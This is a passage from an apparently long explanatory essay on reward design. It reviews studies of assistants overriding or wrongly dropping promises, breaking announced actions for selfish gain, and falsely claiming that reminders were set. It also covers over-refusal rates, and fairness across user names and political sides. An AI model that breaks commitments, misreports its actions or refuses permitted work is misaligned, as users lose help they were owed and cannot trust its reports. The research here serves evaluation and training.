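The policy paragraph reduced unauthorized release in the two models that tracked cancellations best, from 64 to 21 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 28 to 1 per cent for gpt-6.1-sol. It was much less effective against override, which stayed at 62 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and rose from 21 to 49 per cent for gpt-6-luna. Gemma sometimes asked the creditor whether the cancellation stood, was told that it did, and carried out the promise anyway.

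To find out what the models lacked, Wei and colleagues removed the policy and gave the models other information instead. They first added a sentence saying that a promise belongs to the person who received it, and that only this person or someone they name can release it. In a separate condition, they showed the model a note after every message that named the commitment and its creditor. Finally, they added to the note a status line that changed from "open" to "released" after a valid release. The table gives the results for two models.

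| Information supplied | Gemma: override | Gemma: unauthorized release | gpt-6-luna: override | gpt-6-luna: unauthorized release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 19% | 21% | 58% |
| The rule | 46% | 13% | 33% | 55% |
| A note of the creditor | 74% | 3% | 37% | 19% |
| The same note with its status | 32% | 3% | 3% | 10% |

The note without a status line reduced unauthorized release but made override worse, because it still listed the commitment as open after the creditor had cancelled it.

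Letting the smaller models reason before answering also reduced override, from 67 to 33 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53 to 9 per cent for Gemma. But without the policy, models that reasoned dropped more promises on the word of people without standing. Reasoning helped them keep track of what people had said, but didn't help them judge who had standing.

In deployment, nobody would supply a correct note after each message, so Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a commitment ledger. The models used one tool to record a promise and its creditor, and another to change the promise's status. Each model saw its entries after every message. Without the policy, override fell to 6 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, 4 per cent for Gemma and zero for gpt-6-luna. Llama recorded 97 per cent of valid releases but still carried out 24 per cent of the released promises.

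Without the policy, the models also recorded invalid releases after 42 to 85 per cent of messages from people without standing to release the promise, and then acted on the false entries. Gemma's rate of unauthorized release, not counting the promises it would have dropped anyway, rose from 11 to 55 per cent. The ledger resembles the reward machine for the budget promise, with the model labelling the events, and labelling mistakes persist in both.

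Combining the ledger with the policy gave the best results. Adding the ledger to the policy raised accuracy from 49 to 83 per cent for gpt-6-luna, from 63 to 73 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, from 59 to 67 per cent for Gemma, and by 4 or 5 points for the other two models. Only gpt-6-luna's gain was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The chats were scripted and only the creditor ever answered questions, so the percentages may not carry over to real teams.

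### Announcements in one-shot games

In those episodes, models had no incentive to break their promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied games in which players often gain by breaking them. They tested nine models in six games with three to five players. Each player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one. In the fishing game, for example, each player can catch and keep up to five fish, but if the players catch more than three each on average, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.

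On average, the models acted differently from what they had announced in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues sorted these deviations into four kinds by their effects, assuming the other players do what they announced. The examples have three players. In the public goods game, contributions grow by half and all three players share the total equally.

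| Kind of deviation | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | How often models chose it when they could | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No harm | 72.9% | Announces 2 fish while the others announce 8 in total, then catches 1, which saves the lake |
| Selfish | Gains | Harm | 38.4% | Announces a contribution of 5 tokens and gives none, gaining 2.5 while each other player loses 2.5 |
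| Altruistic | No gain | Benefit | 27.7% | Announces 2 fish while the others announce 8 in total, then catches none |
| Sabotaging | No gain | No benefit | 19.3% | Announces 1 fish while the others announce 8 in total, then catches 2, and the lake collapses |

The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of untrustworthiness. In the win-win example, all three players would have ended up with nothing if the player had kept to its announcement, and the other two would be unlikely to object to the smaller catch. The selfish deviations are closer to what people ordinarily mean by breaking a promise.

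Even these announcements lack much of what makes a promise. Shi and colleagues assigned them so that every model would face the same choices, telling each model, "You publicly announced", followed by an action. On Owens's account, a speaker promises only by intending to take on an obligation, and can announce a decision while adding "but I'm not promising". In the games, nobody had asked for the announcement or accepted it, nobody could release the model from it, and there was no later round in which lost trust could matter. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break commitments they made themselves, but did not test this.

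The instructions also told the models to maximise their payout, which depended only on the players' final actions. This gave a model no reason to do what it had announced, and the other players' announcements mattered only as evidence of what they would do. The models may therefore have deviated as much because they were following instructions as because they were indifferent to promises. Still, the deviations show that announcing an action just before the choice is not enough by itself to make a model take that action.

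Shi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to analyse the models' explanations for deviating from their announcements. GPT-5-mini's explanations left out the announcement in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so an omission is weak evidence that a model had overlooked its announcement. The explanations can also contradict the recorded choice. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's explanation gives reasons for keeping its announcement to catch no fish, but its recorded catch is five.

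### Promises that nothing can carry out

Some promises are already defective when the assistant makes them. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow." In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that neither the assistant's tools nor the system running it can carry out. They also count false claims, such as saying "Reminder set" without having set one, and unanchored promises, such as promising a reminder but never using the available reminder tool.

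They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" and "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time." The assistant had one of five tool configurations: no tools, basic tools such as a calculator, or basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass cases to human staff. The prompt either stated or omitted what the assistant could do after its reply, and the assistant was either a general one or a utility company's support agent, which makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 conditions.

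Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed most often when they acted as general assistants with no tools and no statement of their limits. In that condition, 37.2 per cent of their replies contained an empty commitment and 8.7 per cent a false claim, for a total failure rate of 45.9 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent of its replies, and usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted.

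The same GPT model judged all the replies, including its own, so the comparison may favour it. The automatic process found 92 per cent of the failures people had marked, but also flagged some acceptable replies. Counting every disputed case as acceptable would still leave the open models with a failure rate of at least 31.5 per cent.

These rates come from requests chosen to invite promises. Tang and colleagues estimated that chat logs from 2023 and 2024 contained only about 0.4 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. The rate was low because users rarely asked a chatbot to do anything later.

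The open models' failure rate fell to 14.8 per cent when they had a scheduler, although they did not always use it. Excluding replies that mainly asked for details such as the time, 7.6 per cent of promises that required a tool call lacked one.

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes: telling the model what it could and couldn't do after its reply, strictly instructing it to use the right tool or decline, and having it rewrite replies that the automatic check had flagged. The table shows the open models' results as general assistants. Over-refusal is the share of requests the assistant could have fulfilled but declined.

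| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Give strict instructions | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Rewrite flagged replies | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Rewriting was the most effective. It added little over-refusal when the assistant had a scheduler, but 5 points when it had a memory instead. Rewriting also did not change the tool calls, so a user who had asked for a reminder got an honest reply but still no reminder.

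Judging a promise doesn't always require a history, because some empty commitments can be detected when they are made. In the budget example, nobody can tell on Monday whether the assistant will give its warning on Thursday. But if the assistant has no memory across sessions, anyone who knows its configuration can tell on Monday that it can't carry the promise over. If it has a memory but doesn't save the promise, the missing tool call shows the problem just as early.

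A response-level reward model could penalise both faults if its input includes the assistant's tools and tool calls. A rater who sees only the chat might well prefer the confident promise to an honest "I won't remember this on Thursday." To avoid teaching over-refusal, the training comparisons would also need cases where the assistant has the right tool, and where making the promise and using the tool is better than declining.

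### From the models' behaviour to their training

An empty commitment is a fault in a single reply under a given configuration, whereas whether booking Alice's room is right depends on who cancelled it earlier. To avoid the second kind of failure, a model needs the history in its input, but that is not enough. Qwen3.5-9B booked the room even though its transcript contained both the creditor's cancellation and its own acknowledgement. Similarly, many of the reward models' predictions did not change when researchers changed the context.

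All three studies tested policies, not the reward models that may have been used to train them. Qwen3.5-9B might override cancellations because a reward model ignored the history, because its training data contained few cancelled requests, or because it was too small to keep track of them. None of the studies compared a model before and after preference training, which would help separate these explanations. The comparison between the two Qwen models does not isolate the effect of size either, because Wei and colleagues ran the larger one at lower numerical precision and on different software.

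With the policy, gpt-6.1-sol never carried out a released promise and almost never dropped one because of what someone without standing said. A current language model can therefore follow these rules in a scripted chat, but the result doesn't show whether it learned to do so from comparisons between replies, rewards for completed tasks or some other training. Since one paragraph of policy was enough to change its behaviour, it could already tell the speakers apart. It lacked the rule, which an operator can supply without training.

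Wei and colleagues' transcripts could test a reward model directly. In one transcript Alice writes "don't book Maple", and in the other a colleague without standing to release the promise writes the same words. When the agenda becomes final, the reward model would score two replies, one that books the room and one that doesn't. Its ranking should reverse between the transcripts, as in the swapped-turn test, although only the speaker differs.

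Developers could also train on such episodes without human raters, because a program can check whether the assistant booked the room. They would need both kinds of cancellation in the data, or the assistant could earn full reward by treating every cancellation the same way.

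## Fairness between users: a value no single conversation shows

A program that reads one transcript can check whether the assistant booked Alice's room, but not whether the assistant would have treated her differently if she had another name. Equal treatment across names is a policy-level value, which developers study by comparing conversations.

### The same request under different names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared replies to the same request from users with different first names. "First-person fairness" is fairness towards the person using the chatbot, not towards third parties such as job applicants the user is judging. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats, often because its memory had stored it.

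The OpenAI researchers used 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT users, covering 66 tasks such as writing a story or debugging code. Six OpenAI models answered these messages, with the users given names typical of women or men and of four racial groups. The study examined only the first reply because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

GPT-4o then read pairs of replies without knowing which name each one answered. It judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. One request was for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model chooses education with probability p for women and q for men. The study's score is the share of pairs that fit the stereotype minus the share that reverse it:

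p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

If both probabilities are 50 per cent, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype by chance, a quarter reverse it, and the score is zero. If the probabilities are 60 per cent for women and 40 per cent for men, 36 per cent of the pairs fit the stereotype, 16 per cent reverse it, and the score is 20 points. A single pair isn't enough to tell these two models apart.

On random chats, the score for gender was below 0.1 per cent. Stories were the worst task, with GPT-3.5 Turbo scoring more than 2 per cent. The other five models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The quality of replies did not differ significantly by gender or race. GPT-4o's judgments correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 to 0.75 for race, so the racial results are less certain. Scores were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile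 the user wrote.

Some differences were too small for a reader of one chat to notice. In 52.7 per cent of pairs of stories written by GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o judged that the female-named user's story tended more towards female pronouns for the main character. Roughly 1,400 pairs are needed for a gap of 2.7 points from an even split to reach twice the standard error. Not every difference is a fault. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the company wants replies to suit users' preferences, so the study looked specifically for harmful stereotypes.

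OpenAI now runs a smaller and harder version of the test on new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), this version uses more than 600 requests that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or slightly better. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also include the evaluation.

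Swapping names misses differences in how people write and what they ask about. A fixed set of requests can also miss the topics where a model is most biased. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a program that rewrites questions and moves into new subjects to find those topics.

### Opposing political requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics. The two requests in each pair took opposite sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. A model that defends one side in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points gets a low score for even-handedness, even though each user might be content with their reply.

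Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5 scored 89. The table compares the other four models on this measure and two others that a grader can apply to a single reply.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

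Grok 4 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often, yet their even-handedness scores differed by 30 points. Refusals explain only part of this gap. Llama 4 refused 9 per cent of the time, so at most 18 per cent of its pairs could contain a refusal. A grader can detect the rest of the gap only by reading both replies in a pair.

The comparison between companies is rough because some models ran with their usual system prompts and others with none. Graders also disagree about what counts as equal treatment. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Axios' *Anthropic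 tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that GPT-5 showed less political bias than OpenAI's earlier models on OpenAI's own test.

Anthropic also trains Claude for even-handedness by rewarding replies that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. The reward applies to each reply separately, and a reply can fit the trait perfectly even when the reply to the opposite request is shorter or weaker.

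### Two users and two acceptable answers

Suppose a shop lets its support assistant settle a late return with either a refund or store credit. Ashley and Brian describe identical late returns in separate conversations. Either answer is acceptable, as long as both customers get the same one.

If each conversation earns its own reward, the problem of fairness between users has the same structure as the two-state task of Abel and colleagues. The two equal outcomes have the same total value as the two unequal ones, so the equal outcomes can't both be worth more than both unequal ones.

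The reward for Ashley's conversation can depend on every word of it, including her name and anything the assistant promised her, but not on what Brian received. If Ashley had asked the same question twice in one conversation, the reward could favour a second answer that matched the first, because the first would be on record.

The shop could extend this solution by keeping a log of past returns and showing it to both the assistant and the reward model. Fairness would then become a history-dependent value, as it is for a court that follows precedent. But the log would have to include other customers' cases, and it wouldn't help when Ashley and Brian write at the same time.

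Fairness could also mean only that both customers have the same chance of a refund. An assistant that tosses a coin for each customer meets this standard, although the two get different answers half the time. Eloundou and colleagues' score uses this weaker meaning. A developer could lower p − q with rewards on single conversations that subtract a point for each education reply to a woman and add one for each education reply to a man. However, training would push p − q below zero, because the highest reward goes to a model that always suggests engineering to women and education to men.

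### Worst-off users, risk and untested promises

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examine three kinds of task that ordinary rewards usually cannot express. They define a task as a ranking of all policies. Training rarely finds the best policy, so a reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

A task with several goals can judge a policy by the goal on which it does worst. Each goal could be to serve one group of users well. Suppose one policy gives two groups an average quality of 6 each, a second gives them 10 and 4, and a third gives them 4 and 10. The first is best by this standard because its worst-served group gets 6 rather than 4. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of the goals. With equal weights, the three policies score 6, 7 and 7. Giving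 one group more weight raises the score of the policy that favours it, so the first policy never comes out best. Longer transcripts don't help, because the two groups' averages come from different conversations.

In a risk-sensitive task, the designer prefers a safe result to a gamble with a higher average. For example, 5 points for certain may be better than an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Taking the square root of each total before averaging gives the preferred order, with 2.24 for the safe result and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no other Markov reward can reproduce such a transformation on every conceivable trajectory.

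The result has an exception for tree-shaped environments, where different paths never lead to the same state. A conversation is tree-shaped if the state is the whole transcript, so the result is no obstacle to a reward model that reads all of it. But it is still an obstacle if the risk concerns a total over many conversations, such as how many users an assistant misleads in a week.

Modal tasks depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it does. The budget assistant would meet a similar requirement by keeping a copy of the old figures. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express the task, for instance by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. But those states differ between environments, so no single reward works in all of them.

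Trustworthiness poses a related problem. Skalse and Abate consider what the environment would allow, whereas trust, as philosophers describe it, involves faith in someone's character and so in what they would do if circumstances changed. Suppose one assistant keeps every promise and another keeps its promises unless it would benefit from breaking them. If breaking a promise is never beneficial during training, the two produce identical transcripts, and no reward can distinguish them, even one based on a million conversations. If it is beneficial in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case.

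Developers can instead create the temptation, as Williams and colleagues did with the booking error the user could not see. The assistant's response is then in the transcript, where an ordinary reward can penalise it. This works only for the kinds of temptation developers think of, and only if the assistant can't tell a test from real use.

### Rewarding many conversations together

For Ashley and Brian, the simplest remedy is to reward the pair, with 1 point if their answers match and 0 if they don't. If Ashley gets a refund with probability p and Brian with probability q, the expected reward is

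p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which reaches 1 only when both always get a refund or both always get credit. Anthropic's grader could supply a similar reward for political requests, although Anthropic presents it as an evaluation.

A reward for equal chances needs at least two answers for each customer. Suppose A1 and A2 are Ashley's answers and B1 and B2 are Brian's, with a refund counted as 1 and credit as 0. If Ashley's chance of a refund is p and Brian's is q, the average of (A1 − B1)(A2 − B2) is (p − q)², so a penalty equal to this product is smallest on average when the chances are equal.

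Larger batches can reveal rarer patterns. Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 counselling replies at a time so that it could detect recurring habits, but 32 replies are far too few to reveal a tilt like the one in GPT-4o mini's stories. Scoring a whole batch also has the same credit assignment problem as scoring a whole conversation.

General-utility reinforcement learning replaces the sum of rewards with a function of the whole distribution of a policy's behaviour. Convex reinforcement learning is the case in which training minimises a convex function of that distribution, such as a squared difference. The shop could maximise

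average satisfaction − λ(p − q)²,

where λ sets the importance of equal treatment. Skalse and Abate suggest training on smooth objectives of this sort by working out how a small change in the policy would alter the objective, then moving the policy in the direction that improves it.

In the shop, each such step acts like a temporary reward on single conversations. A refund to Ashley lowers the reward by 2λ(p − q), and a refund to Brian raises it by the same amount. If λ is 1, p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the adjustment is 0.4 points. It shrinks to zero as the two rates converge and changes sign if Brian's rate overtakes Ashley's, whereas a fixed reward would keep favoring refunds to Brian.

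The developer must therefore keep estimating both rates during training, for every kind of request and every group of users. Detecting a small difference between the rates takes many conversations. The developer also needs to know which group each user belongs to. Eloundou and colleagues inferred this from names, considered two genders and four racial groups, and used only English messages. Training on their measure could leave differences by age, dialect or income unchanged.

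The shop could also use a constraint, maximising satisfaction only among policies whose refund rates for different groups are within two percentage points of each other. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward generally can't express a ranking that sets a threshold for one goal before maximising another, but algorithms for training under such constraints exist. Someone must still choose the threshold. Equality alone is also a poor goal because, as Eloundou and colleagues point out, a chatbot that never responds has no name bias.

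### Deciding the answer in advance

The shop could avoid all of this by deciding that late returns get a refund. A reward of 1 for each refund then makes refunding both customers the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate note that an ordinary reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. On this view, a good enough rule for each case makes it unnecessary to compare cases, because Ashley and Brian get the same answer when each gets the right one.

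Eloundou and colleagues' results give this view some support. They compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, and the final models' stereotype scores were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller, although other late training steps may have contributed. In one example, users named Melissa and Anthony asked GPT-4o mini, "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, it told Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony about chromosomes. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

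The formula for the best policy under RLHF suggests how training on single replies could have this effect. Suppose the reference policy gives Ashley a refund 60 per cent of the time and Brian 40 per cent, and the penalty for drifting from that policy has a weight β of 1. If a refund scores 2 points more than credit for both users, their refund rates rise to 92 and 83 per cent, so the gap falls from 20 points to 9. If the two answers score the same, the penalty preserves the whole gap. Training on single replies thus reduces unequal treatment more when one answer is clearly better than when several are acceptable.

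Written guidance can help an assistant choose a rule where nobody has set one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most senders are probably curious or concerned about safety, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million would cause harm.

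This exercise adds up the interests of everyone who might send the same message. If answering gives 999 users a benefit of 1 point each and lets one user do 500 points of harm, answering is worth about half a point per reply. If the harm is 5,000 points, declining is better. A reward on single replies can represent either result.

Fairness, by contrast, often involves different messages. A request with Ashley's name in the transcript differs from one with Brian's, and a request for an essay supporting a Republican policy differs from a request for one supporting a Democratic policy. Claude would have to imagine the other request and estimate how it would have answered. Anthropic can compare Claude's actual answers across many conversations. One reason Anthropic gives for Claude to follow its more specific guidelines is that Anthropic can see patterns that individual conversations may not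 reveal.

A fixed rule is also a poor fit for tasks where variety matters. Nobody wants every story to have a heroine, or every story to have a hero. A reasonable aim is a mixture that doesn't depend on the user's name. When stories are rewarded individually, expected reward is linear in the share of heroines, so an even mixture is best only if every other mixture is equally good. The drift penalty can favour a particular mixture, but only by pulling the model towards the reference policy's mixture.

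Giving everyone the same answer to a contested question treats users equally but may push them all the same way. Anthropic warns in the constitution that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so.

Even when a rule is clear, the shop needs to compare users, because raters and reward models can apply the rule unevenly. If reviewers overlook a wrongly denied refund slightly more often in Brian's conversations than in Ashley's, each mistake looks isolated. The shop would have to compare refund rates across many customers to see that its assistant follows the rule more often for one group than another.
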